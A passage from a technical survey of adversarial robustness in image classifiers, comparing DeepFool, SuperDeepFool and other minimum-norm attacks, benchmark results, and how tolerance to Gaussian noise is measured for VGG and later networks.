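SuperDeepFool combines this projection with DeepFool. It first runs DeepFool until the class changes from $k_0$ to some other class $l$, at a point $\tilde{x}$. Next it computes the gradient difference $w = \nabla f_l(\tilde{x}) - \nabla f_{k_0}(\tilde{x})$ and replaces the current point with

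$$x = x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0)^\top w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

The projection starts from the original image $x_0$, so it corrects the drift that builds up when DeepFool's steps change direction. It multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of the angle, so it never makes the perturbation longer. If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the class, SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool again from the new point and projects again. The loop ends when a projected point is in a different class, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found took fewer than five or six rounds. A line search then shortens the perturbation. In the example, projecting from DeepFool's end point gives a length of 0.512, and the line search reduces it to 0.442, which matches the true minimum to three decimal places.

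Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried other ways of alternating DeepFool steps with projections. Their test network resembled a small VGG, with four convolutional layers of 3 by 3 filters, max-pooling after every second one, and then three fully connected layers. On CIFAR-10 images, DeepFool's perturbations had a median length of 0.15 and took 14 gradient computations. Alternating one DeepFool step with one projection reduced the median to 0.13, one step with three projections to 0.14, and three steps with one projection to 0.11. The standard version, which takes DeepFool steps until the class changes before each projection, reached 0.10 using 32 gradient computations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suspect that several projections in a row undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

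SuperDeepFool's developers proved that repeated projection either converges to a perpendicular perturbation or shrinks the perturbation to nothing. They have no such proof for the whole algorithm, and even a perpendicular perturbation isn't guaranteed to be the shortest. From $(0, 0)$ in the example above, SuperDeepFool stops at $(1, 0)$, as DeepFool does, because projecting a perpendicular perturbation leaves it unchanged. On real networks, SuperDeepFool raised the cosines to 0.92 on LeNet, 0.80 on WRN-28-10 and 0.72 on ResNet-18. A cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 44°, so SuperDeepFool's perturbations may not be the shortest either.

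### Other minimum-norm attacks

Five other attacks provide a check on both algorithms:

- **C&W**, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimises the length of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty for failing to change the class. It has to repeat the search with different weights for each image, which makes it very slow.
- **DDN** (decoupling direction and norm) moves the image along the gradient and then rescales the perturbation to a set length. It reduces that length when the class has changed and increases it when it hasn't.
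- **FMN** (fast minimum-norm), by Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extends DDN to other norms. It uses the linear distance formula to set the length until it first changes the class, and takes smaller and smaller steps so that it settles near the boundary.
- **FAB** (fast adaptive boundary), by Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, projects onto a linear approximation of the boundary, as DeepFool does. It also keeps the search close to the original image and every pixel within its legal range.
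- **ALMA** (augmented Lagrangian method for adversarial attacks) also penalises failure to change the class, but adjusts the weight of the penalty during a single run.

The table shows the median l2 norms that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, followed by the average number of gradient computations per image. Each attack succeeded on at least 97% of the images.

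| Attack | WRN-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | ResNet-50 after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26; 14 | 0.31; 23 | 1.36; 34 |
| C&W | 0.12; 90,000 | 0.21; 82,667 | 1.17; 52,000 |
| DDN | 0.13; 100 | 0.17; 1,000 | 1.10; 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.11; 100 | 0.10; 900 | 0.81; 900 |
| FMN | 0.11; 100 | 0.10; 1,000 | 0.82; 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10; 100 | 0.10; 100 | 0.85; 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09; 25 | 0.09; 37 | 0.80; 49 |

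On the ordinary ResNet-50, DeepFool's median was 3.4 times SuperDeepFool's. SuperDeepFool's lead over FAB, FMN and ALMA was much smaller, and can't be measured precisely from medians rounded to two decimals. Its main advantage over these three was that it needed less computation. These attacks work very differently but gave similar medians, which suggests that the true median isn't far below 0.09, though they could all be missing the same shorter perturbations.

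The WRN-28-10 figures are less certain. In their line-search test, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reported a DeepFool median of 0.19, not 0.26, for an ordinarily trained network of this design. DeepFool overestimates the minimum perturbation for this design by a factor of two or three.

After adversarial training, DeepFool's median distance on ResNet-50 was only 1.7 times SuperDeepFool's, a smaller ratio than before training. This difference distorts DeepFool's comparison of the two versions of the network. Adversarial training increased the median distance by a factor of 4.4 according to DeepFool, but by a factor of about nine according to SuperDeepFool.

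More elaborate attacks can be misleading in this way too. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained one WRN-28-10 on images perturbed by SuperDeepFool and another on images perturbed by DDN. The first network's mean distance was 22% to 39% longer than the second's when measured by DDN, FAB, ALMA or SuperDeepFool, but FMN gave almost the same distance for both, 1.48 and 1.47. On the network trained against it, SuperDeepFool also found shorter perturbations than the other attacks did, so that network hadn't simply learned to make SuperDeepFool fail.

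SuperDeepFool doesn't always find the shortest perturbations. On a hardened MNIST network, its median perturbation size was 1.37, compared with 1.26 for ALMA, though ALMA used 1,000 gradient computations and SuperDeepFool used 52. DeepFool's median was 5.31, and it failed on 6.6% of the images. C&W failed on more than 95%.

### Why linear steps go wrong so early

In a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation of length 0.09 changes the pixel values by a root mean square of about 0.06 grey levels. DeepFool's perturbation, of length 0.31, changes them by about 0.2. Rounding the pixel values to whole grey levels would erase most of either perturbation. One might expect a linear approximation to be almost perfect for such small changes.

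Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, found that a network's response can stop being close to linear after a very small change to the image. They perturbed ImageNet photographs by increasing amounts and recorded when the change in the network's internal representation, rather than in its class scores, first differed from its linear prediction by more than 10% in size or direction. For three ordinarily trained networks, including a ResNet-50, the median was 0.12 to 0.16 grey levels along random directions, or a length of about 0.2. Along the direction in which the representation is most sensitive, the median for ResNet-50 was at or below the smallest change they tested, 0.0066 grey levels, or a length of 0.01.

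The shortest adversarial perturbation is about 0.09 long, at least nine times the range in which the linear prediction stays accurate along that most sensitive direction. DeepFool's first step may well rely on a poor approximation, although the shortest perturbation need not follow that direction. Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested DeepFool and found that it tends to need more iterations on images where the linear range is shorter.

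### Max-pooling and VGG networks

In another experiment, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and MobileNet (a small network designed for phones) with and without pooling layers, each until the training loss reached zero. The table shows the median perturbation lengths.

| Attack | ResNet-18, no pooling | ResNet-18, max-pooling | MobileNet, no pooling | MobileNet, max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
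| DeepFool | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| C&W | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| DDN | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| FMN | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| ALMA | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Max-pooling seems to make the networks somewhat more robust, since every attack needed longer perturbations when it was present. In a separate test, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with a limit of 2/255 on the change to any pixel value. ResNet-18 still classified 17.2% of the images correctly with max-pooling, compared with 1.1% without it.

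DeepFool greatly overestimated the improvement from pooling. On ResNet-18, the median perturbation length rose by 125% with pooling when measured with DeepFool, but by 31% when measured with SuperDeepFool. DeepFool's perturbations were 2.5 times as long as SuperDeepFool's without pooling and 4.3 times as long with it. On MobileNet, the ratio rose from about 2.6 to 4.1.

The cause is unclear. The gradient of a max-pooling layer jumps whenever a different value becomes the largest, which could make a linear approximation inaccurate. But replacing the maximum with the square root of the sum of squares, a much smoother operation, had nearly the same effect. The medians on ResNet-18 were then 0.91 for DeepFool and 0.22 for SuperDeepFool. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also found that ResNet-18's scores were less curved with max-pooling than without it, which should have made DeepFool more accurate.

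VGG-16 and VGG-19 have five max-pooling layers each, so DeepFool may overestimate their adversarial distances by a large factor. However, the experiment didn't include a VGG network. The miniature VGG in the SuperDeepFool test had two max-pooling layers, and DeepFool's median distance was only 1.5 times SuperDeepFool's. The published DeepFool distances for VGG networks are probably too large, but it is unclear from these results whether the factor is 1.5 or 4. If they are too large, the true gap between adversarial distance and tolerance to random noise would be wider than the gap calculated from them.

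### AttackBench

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues were testing their own algorithm against its competitors, so an outside comparison is useful. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, limiting each to 2,000 passes through the network per image, forward and backward combined. It didn't include SuperDeepFool.

Their score starts from the robust accuracy $\rho(\varepsilon)$, which is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly when an attack may use perturbations of length up to $\varepsilon$. A better attack makes this curve fall sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. For each image, Cinà and colleagues took the shortest perturbation that any of the attacks found, and used these to draw a best possible curve. With $A$ for the area under the tested attack's curve, $A^*$ for the area under the best curve, and $\varepsilon_0$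 for the length at which the best curve reaches zero, the optimality of an attack is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0%. Because the score isn't a ratio of distances, an attack can score more than 50% even when its perturbations are, on average, twice as long as necessary. For example, if the best perturbations average 0.1 in length and the most robust image needs 0.4, an attack whose perturbations average 0.2 and never exceed 0.4 scores $(0.4 - 0.2)/(0.4 - 0.1)$, or 67%.

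DDN and APGD tied for the highest average l2 score over five CIFAR-10 networks, at 92.9%. APGD was designed for fixed budgets, and Cinà and colleagues combined it with a search for the smallest budget. FMN scored 90.8%. DeepFool was among the five worst, with 40.6% for its best-known library version. Its score varied widely by network, from 67% on an undefended WRN-28-10 to 58%, 50%, 27% and 1% on four hardened networks.

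DeepFool used far less computation than competing attacks. On the undefended network, the library version made about 160 passes per image, compared with DDN's 2,000, so DeepFool's low rank partly reflects a choice of speed over accuracy. The quality of the code also mattered, as another library's version of DeepFool used the full 2,000 passes and scored only 48% on the same network.

AttackBench supports the finding that DeepFool's estimates are much too long, but it also gives some reason to doubt the exact ranking of the other attacks in the SuperDeepFool tests. In AttackBench, DDN came first on ImageNet, ahead of FMN. In the SuperDeepFool tests, DDN's median perturbation on the ordinary ResNet-50 was 70% longer than FMN's. Different settings or code could explain this. AttackBench's best curve is made of upper bounds, so an attack could score 100% without finding the true minimum.

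### Exact distances and lower bounds

Mixed-integer programming can find the exact adversarial distance for a small enough network. Each ReLU unit is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and the problem is easy. The solver searches over the states and the perturbation together, and rules out large groups of state combinations without checking each one. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations, and VGG-16 has about 13.6 million units. Croce and Hein note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and that solving it exactly takes too much computation for large, normally trained networks.

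It takes less computation to prove that no perturbation below a certain length can change the class. If the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the boundary must be at least $f(x)/L$ away. In the running example, the score at $(0, 0.5)$ is 0.75. Within a distance of 0.5 of that point, $y$ is at most 1, so the gradient's length $\sqrt{1 + 4y^2}$ is at most 2.24. The boundary is therefore at least $0.75/2.24 = 0.335$ away. Combined with the line search, this puts the true distance between 0.335 and 0.457. For deep networks, the simplest way to find $L$ is to multiply together the most that each layer can amplify a change in its input. The product is usually so large that the lower bound is too small to be useful.

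One solution is to design a classifier for which good lower bounds are easier to find. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) describes a model that reconstructs each image once for every class and classifies it mainly by how closely each reconstruction matches. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ changes the distance between an image and any fixed reconstruction by at most $\epsilon$, so the class scores can change only gradually. Calculating the lower bound requires the best reconstruction for each class. Because the search for it takes place in a space with few dimensions, the result is probably close to the best, but this isn't guaranteed. This approach doesn't work for VGG networks, which make no reconstructions.

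Some results bound the error of an estimate near the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues quote one from *On the minimal adversarial perturbation for deep neural networks with provable estimation error* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022). For any angle $\theta$ between 0° and 90°, the gradient at an image close enough to the boundary differs in direction by less than $\theta$ from the gradient at the nearest boundary point. If the boundary is also nearly flat there, a search along the image's gradient finds a perturbation at most about $1/\cos\theta$ times the minimum length, or 41% too long for $\theta = 45°$. The proof assumes that the gradient changes continuously, but a VGG network's gradient jumps. Applying the result also requires knowing how close to the boundary an image must be, which depends on how quickly the gradient changes direction.

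### When gradients are uninformative

A high success rate doesn't show that DeepFool's distances are accurate. The network on which it scored 1% in AttackBench has a defence that makes its gradients unreliable. The library version of DeepFool changed the class of every image, but with perturbations far longer than necessary. A very small gradient makes DeepFool take a huge step, and a gradient that points the wrong way sends it in a poor direction. FAB, which uses a similar linear approximation, also scored about 1% on this network, while APGD scored as high as 96%.

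Gradients can become uninformative even when a network has no defence against attacks. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, used the fast gradient sign method to get upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. When they trained networks well past the point of lowest test loss, the gradient of the loss became so small at many points far from the boundary that the computer often rounded it to zero. The attack worked much less well at those points. DeepFool should be less affected because it uses raw class scores instead of the loss.

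Some recent studies measure boundary distances without DeepFool. Paiton and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser that minimises a weighted combination of perturbation length and classification loss, and they searched separately for the right weighting. They describe the resulting distances as empirical upper bounds.

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still used DeepFool to measure distances in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*. They placed a filter modelled on the electrical connections between retinal cells in front of several networks, including a VGG-19, which then classified 68% of the images correctly under a strong iterative attack. They measured the DeepFool distances on a ResNet-50 trained on grey CIFAR-10 images. With the filter, DeepFool needed more than ten times as many iterations as with the other defences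 they tested, and its perturbations were the second longest. Yue and colleagues suggested that the filter surrounds each image with a deep well that attacks struggle to escape.

In a follow-up experiment, Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as a network layer so that gradients could pass through it, and the attacks it had resisted now succeeded. They concluded that the filter probably hides the true gradient. This simpler explanation could account for DeepFool's extra iterations and longer perturbations even if the filter had not moved the boundary.

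## How tolerance to random noise is measured, and how VGG networks fare

Tests with random noise need only a network's predictions, so misleading gradients don't affect these tests, though they can spoil DeepFool's estimates. In a direction search, researchers move an image along a random direction until its predicted class changes. In a fixed-noise test, they add noise of a set strength to many images and count the errors. Both procedures are simple, but small choices in how to run them can change the result by a factor of two or more.

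### Searching along a random direction

Drawing $d$ numbers from a standard normal distribution and dividing the resulting vector by its length gives a random direction $v$. All directions are equally likely because the probability density of the normal vector depends only on its length. Since $v$ has length 1, its entries have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

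Next, the experimenter classifies $x + tv$ and $x - tv$ for $t = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ until one of the two images leaves the original class. Suppose this first happens at $t = 53$. The crossing is then between 52 and 53, and bisection can locate it more precisely by classifying the image at 52.5, keeping the half in which the class changes, and repeating. The search takes a little over a hundred forward passes. It gives the distance for one direction and one image, so the experimenter repeats it for many directions and images.

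Fawzi and colleagues defined the random-direction distance in this two-sided way. A one-sided search tests only $x + tv$, so its results aren't comparable with theirs. If the decision boundary is a single flat surface, almost every line through the image crosses it exactly once, and a one-sided search misses that crossing for half of all directions.

### Adding noise of a fixed strength

A fixed-noise test adds Gaussian noise with a chosen standard deviation $\sigma$ to each image, and the network classifies the noisy images. The test can report the noise error rate, which is the share of noisy images the network misclassifies, or the share whose predicted class differs from the one for the clean image. The second quantity is closer to what a direction search measures.

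The length of this noise is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is 38.8 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 224 by 224 colour image. It barely varies between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

This connects the two procedures. If moving up to 39 units one way along each direction changes the class in 12% of directions, then noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ should change the class in about 12% of draws. Repeating the test with different values of $\sigma$ gives the whole distribution of one-sided distances. The match is exact only if the image doesn't re-enter its original class farther along the same direction.

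Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, combined the two procedures into a single measure. They fixed a share $\varepsilon$ of changed predictions and looked for the smallest noise scale that reaches it:

$$r_\varepsilon(x) = \min |\alpha| \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\{\hat{k}(x + \alpha v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\} \ge \varepsilon,$$

where $v$ is now a random noise vector with a typical length of about 1. They measured this for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images with $\varepsilon = 1.5\%$. In another test, on 30,000 images, they added noise only to the brightest pixels and used $\varepsilon = 15\%$.

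The choice of $\varepsilon$ has a large effect on the measured tolerance. For a single flat boundary, the formula linking the noise error rate to the adversarial distance implies that the noise must be about twice as long for $\varepsilon = 15\%$ as for $\varepsilon = 1.5\%$. The median two-sided distance is about three times the 1.5% length. Two studies of the same network could therefore report tolerances that differ by a factor of three simply because they define tolerance differently.

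### Clipping and resizing

Random noise pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1. If an image's values are spread evenly between these limits, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ puts about 8% of them out of range. Most experimenters clip such values back to the nearest limit, which reduces the noise's norm and changes its direction. A black pixel can only become brighter, so clipping removes half of the noise there and makes dark areas lighter on average.

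Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, showed how to compensate for the length that noise loses to clipping. Suppose an image has two values, 0.9 and 0.5, and we add noise of length 0.4 that would raise each by 0.283. Clipping at 1 limits the first rise to 0.1, so the actual length is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.283^2} = 0.3$. To bring the length back to 0.4, the second value must rise by $\sqrt{0.4^2 - 0.1^2} = 0.387$.

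Scaling up the noise pushes more of the image's 150,528 values to their limits, so the correction has to account for further clipping. Earlier software found the right scale by binary search. Rauber and Bethge instead sorted the values by the scale at which each reaches its limit. Between two neighbouring scales in this list, the squared length of the clipped noise grows linearly with the square of the scale, so one pass through the list gives the exact scale needed. Clipping still changes the direction of the noise, even after its length is corrected.

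Shrinking an image after noise is added also weakens the noise, because it averages neighbouring pixels. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, calculated that shrinking a 384 by 384 image to 224 by 224 with proper smoothing leaves about a third of the noise energy per pixel. This lowers the standard deviation by about 40%. A reported $\sigma$ is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenters also state the image size at which they added the noise.

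### Crossings that a search misses

Bisection finds a change of class, but not necessarily the nearest one. Suppose an image leaves its class at $t = 30$, re-enters it at 45 and leaves again at 80. Bisection starting from the interval 0 to 100 tests 50 and 75, finds the original class at both, and converges to 80. A test with noise of fixed length 60 would also miss the first crossing, since the image is back in its original class at that distance.

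Increasing the noise length in small steps before bisecting mostly solves this problem, though a step can still skip over a very narrow region. Franceschi and colleagues searched exhaustively over the noise length instead of bisecting.

Some directions may never lead to another class, or not within any reasonable distance. Franceschi and colleagues set the distance to infinity when no noise length produces the required share of class changes. Many experimenters will instead stop at some maximum distance. Leaving out the failed searches or recording them at that maximum then makes the network look less tolerant than it is. With clipping, the search has a natural end, because every value eventually reaches 0 or 1. Even unlimited noise can then move an image with evenly spread values only about 224 units.

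### Averages and the number of draws

A direction almost parallel to the boundary reaches it only very far away. For a single flat boundary, the distance is more than five times the median for one direction in ten, and more than fifty times the median for one in a hundred. The true mean is infinite, so the average over a sample never settles as more directions are added. A maximum search distance makes the mean finite but dependent on that maximum. The median is a much better summary, and failed searches do not affect it as long as one counts them as infinite and they make up fewer than half of the total.

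Testing a single random direction per image reveals little about that image's tolerance to noise. If the decision boundary is flat, half of all directions give a distance either below 0.6 times the median or above 2.1 times it. Fawzi and colleagues also give theoretical bounds that are much wider for a single random direction than for a subspace of a few hundred dimensions, and they describe this as unavoidable.

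Fixed-noise tests need many draws per image when errors are rare. If noise changes an image's class 1.5% of the time, there is a 22% chance that 100 draws will show no change. An error rate over a collection is easier to estimate, because one draw per image is enough if there are thousands of images. With 10,000 images and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points. But the same 20% rate could mean that the network fails on a fifth of the draws for every image, or that it always fails on a fifth of the images.

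### Dodge and Karam's tests of VGG-16

In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) ran an early large test of noise on ImageNet networks. They added Gaussian noise to 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, with standard deviations from 10 to 100 grey levels in steps of 10. At VGG-16's input size, such noise has a length of 15 to 152 on the 0 to 1 scale before clipping. They compared VGG-16 with GoogLeNet, CaffeNet and VGG-CNN-S, a slower and more accurate relative of VGG-F.

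All four networks lost accuracy steadily as the noise increased. At a standard deviation of 90, their accuracy averaged less than 20%, although people could still easily recognise the images. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet declined more slowly than the two networks with only five convolutional layers, and VGG-16 did best overall. Dodge and Karam suggested that greater depth might leave more room to learn features that noise doesn't affect, but this is little more than a guess because they tested only four networks, which differ in many other ways. They plotted each network's accuracy without listing the numbers, so VGG-16's exact scores are hard to quote.

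Individual images can be misclassified at much lower noise levels than these averages suggest. In one example, VGG-16 mistook a Persian cat for a chow-chow, a breed of dog, after Dodge and Karam added noise with a stated variance of 50. That is a standard deviation of about 7 grey levels, below the weakest noise in their main test.

They also compared VGG-16's internal responses to clean and noisy images. In the first convolutional layer, noise produced many responses that the clean image did not. The responses in the last convolutional layer looked less noisy, but they were very different from those to the clean image. Training on noisy images helps. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned VGG-16 on such images and found that it did well on noise but poorly on blur.

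### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a fixed set of distorted images that makes such tests easier to compare. It applies 15 kinds of distortion, including Gaussian noise, to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The table shows the standard deviations of the Gaussian noise, taken from a copy of the benchmark's code in YAMLE, a Python library. The lengths are for a 224 by 224 colour image on the 0 to 1 scale, and the last column assumes that the pixel values are evenly spread.

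| Severity | Standard deviation | In grey levels | Length before clipping | Length after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 31 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 47 | 43 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 70 | 63 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 101 | 86 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 147 | 114 |

Clipping shortens the noise vector by 4% at the lowest severity and 23% at the highest. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the images contain slight compression damage as well as noise. The benchmark's instructions, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using these files rather than generating new noise, because everyone then tests on the same images.

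A network's benchmark score for each kind of distortion is its total error over the five severities as a percentage of AlexNet's. VGG-19 scored 89 on Gaussian noise, meaning that its error was 89% of AlexNet's. AlexNet's average error was 88.6%, so VGG-19's was $0.89 \times 88.6\% \approx 79\%$. The table converts the other scores in the same way. VGG-11 is the 11-layer version, and batch normalisation is a later technique that keeps the responses within each layer on a standard scale.

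| Network | Error on clean images | Score for Gaussian noise | Average error under noise | Increase in error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 89% | 45 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 97 | 86% | 55 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 89 | 79% | 51 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 82 | 73% | 47 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 87 | 77% | 47 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 80 | 71% | 47 |

VGG-19 classified about 21% of the noisy images correctly, compared with AlexNet's 11%, but its accuracy fell further, from a much higher starting point. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on distorted images came from better general accuracy, not from better resistance to distortion. The Gaussian noise results fit this conclusion, but they don't measure how much noise VGG-19 tolerates before it starts to fail, because the score combines errors from noise of length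 31 with errors from noise almost five times as long.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, uses much weaker noise and measures how often the prediction differs from the one for the clean image. AlexNet changed its prediction for 24% of these noisy images, VGG-19 for 18%, VGG-19 with batch normalisation for 16% and ResNet-50 for 14%. Many of the images whose predictions changed probably had two classes with nearly equal scores before the noise was added.

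### How current models score

These VGG results are now mainly of historical interest, because the best current models do far better. Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise. The noise's standard deviation ranged from 0.2 to 0.44, which covers roughly the upper half of ImageNet-C's range and goes slightly beyond it. ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, scored 85.8% on clean images and 76.6% on noisy ones. Another transformer scored 77.5% on noisy images, and 37 models scored higher than that. VGG-19 scored about 21% on ImageNet-C, where the noise was weaker on average. The comparison is rough, because Kim and colleagues generated their own noise instead of using the stored ImageNet-C images.

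Not all transformers tolerate noise well. A very small one scored 78.4% on clean images but only 30.5% with noise. Training data also seems to matter. ViT-B/16 scored 62.2% with noise when trained only on the standard ImageNet images, and 71.2% when first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet.

Strong noise still reduces the accuracy of widely used models such as CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP on ImageNet-C and found that Gaussian noise visibly reduced its accuracy from severity 3 upwards, with the largest drop at severity 5. Kim and colleagues traced part of CLIP's sensitivity to noise to its preprocessing, which divides each colour channel by about 0.27, while many other transformers divide by 0.5. When they fine-tuned CLIP to recognise cat and dog breeds, switching to 0.5 raised its accuracy on noisy images from 70.2% to 77.3%.

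Two of their other findings concern features of the VGG design, one of which is max-pooling. If four neighbouring values are equal apart from independent noise, averaging them cuts the mean squared error to a quarter of the noise variance. Taking the largest raises it to 1.55 times the variance, because the largest value is usually one that the noise has increased. Replacing the single max-pooling layer in a ResNet-50 with average pooling improved accuracy under noise by 1 to 16 percentage points on all five small image collections they tested. VGG-16 and VGG-19 each have five max-pooling layers and might benefit as well.

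Kim and colleagues also found that larger filters in the first layer smooth out more noise, which suggests that VGG's 3 by 3 filters are a poor choice. But in Dodge and Karam's test, VGG-16 tolerated noise better than VGG-CNN-S, which has 7 by 7 first-layer filters, and CaffeNet, which has 11 by 11 filters. VGG-16's greater depth and higher accuracy on clean images may have outweighed the disadvantage of its small filters. Kim and colleagues' results are better evidence about filter size because the networks they compared were otherwise alike.

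## Why random noise must be about the square root of d times larger

The noise in Dodge and Karam's main test had a length of at least 15 at VGG-16's input size, while SuperDeepFool changed a ResNet-50's classification with perturbations of median length 0.09. Geometry can explain a gap this wide without anything peculiar to neural networks. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, including the most direct one to the decision boundary. A random perturbation therefore moves the image almost entirely parallel to the boundary.

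### One flat boundary

Suppose the boundary near an image $x$ is flat and lies at distance $r$. Let $u$ be the vector of length 1 that points from $x$ straight at it. A step of length $t$ along a random direction $v$ brings the image closer to the boundary by $t\,(v^\top u)$, so the line through $x$ along $v$ meets the boundary at a distance of

$$D = \frac{r}{|v^\top u|}.$$

If we rotate the axes so that $u$ points along the first one, $v^\top u$ is the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical size of $v^\top u$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the typical distance is $\sqrt{d}\,r$.

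When $d$ is large, $\sqrt{d}\,(v^\top u)$ almost exactly follows the distribution of a standard normal variable $Z$, so $D = \sqrt{d}\,r/|Z|$. Half of all draws have $|Z|$ below 0.674, so the median random-direction distance is $\sqrt{d}\,r/0.674$, or $1.48\sqrt{d}\,r$. This median is 575 times the adversarial distance for a 224 by 224 colour image, where $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, and 42 times for an MNIST digit.

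The same formula explains why the mean is infinite. A very large distance requires a $Z$ very close to zero, where the normal density is highest. The probability that $D$ exceeds a large value $T$ is about $0.8\sqrt{d}\,r/T$, which shrinks too slowly as $T$ grows for the mean to be finite.

### Noise of a fixed strength

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount. The standard deviation of this amount is also $\sigma$, whatever the input dimension. The class changes when the noise moves the image more than $r$ towards the boundary, which happens with probability

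$$P = \Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the network classifies the clean image correctly, this is its noise error rate on that image.

The input dimension $d$ matters only because noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$; the formula itself doesn't contain $d$. The table applies the formula to a 224 by 224 colour image with $r = 0.09$, the median that SuperDeepFool found for ResNet-50.

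| Standard deviation | In grey levels | Length | Length divided by $r$ | Draws that change the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0225 | 6 | 8.7 | 97 | 0.003% |
| 0.039 | 10 | 15 | 167 | 1% |
| 0.09 | 23 | 35 | 388 | 16% |
| 0.133 | 34 | 52 | 575 | 25% |
| 0.27 | 69 | 105 | 1,164 | 37% |

Noise must be about 170 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the class in even 1% of draws. Noise as long as the median random-direction distance changes the class in 25% of draws, not 50%, because each draw moves the image only one way along its line. With a single flat boundary, noise of any strength changes the class in at most 50% of draws.

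If the noise were only as long as the adversarial perturbation, $\sigma$ would be $r/388$, and the chance of a class change would be less than one in $10^{32{,}000}$, even though the other class fills half of the space in this example. Random noise can miss a very large region that begins a short distance away. Adversarial images therefore needn't be scattered like the rational numbers, though Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that they were.

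Real images have more than one rival class, which makes noise somewhat more effective but reduces only the constant in front of $\sqrt{d}$. Suppose ten flat boundaries all lie at distance $r$, in mutually perpendicular directions. The median distance to the nearest boundary in a random direction is $0.55\sqrt{d}\,r$, compared with $1.48\sqrt{d}\,r$ for a single boundary. With 999 such boundaries, one for every other ImageNet class, it would be $0.29\sqrt{d}\,r$, which is still 114 times the adversarial distance.

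### The first proof, for linear classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the square-root relation for two-class linear classifiers. They defined noise tolerance as the greatest noise length at which no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random directions change the class. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, by their theorem, this length is between about $0.31\sqrt{d}$ and $0.69\sqrt{d}$ times the adversarial distance. The normal formula gives $0.43\sqrt{d}$, within that range.

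Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard also measured both distances for support vector machines, which choose the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. A linear support vector machine has a flat boundary, while the quadratic and cubic versions can have curved ones. The two tasks were to separate handwritten 4s from 5s and CIFAR-10 aeroplanes from cars, with every image scaled to a length of 1. The last column of the table gives the ratio that the normal formula predicts for a flat boundary.

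| Task and classifier | Adversarial distance | Noise length for 1% changes | Ratio | Predicted ratio |
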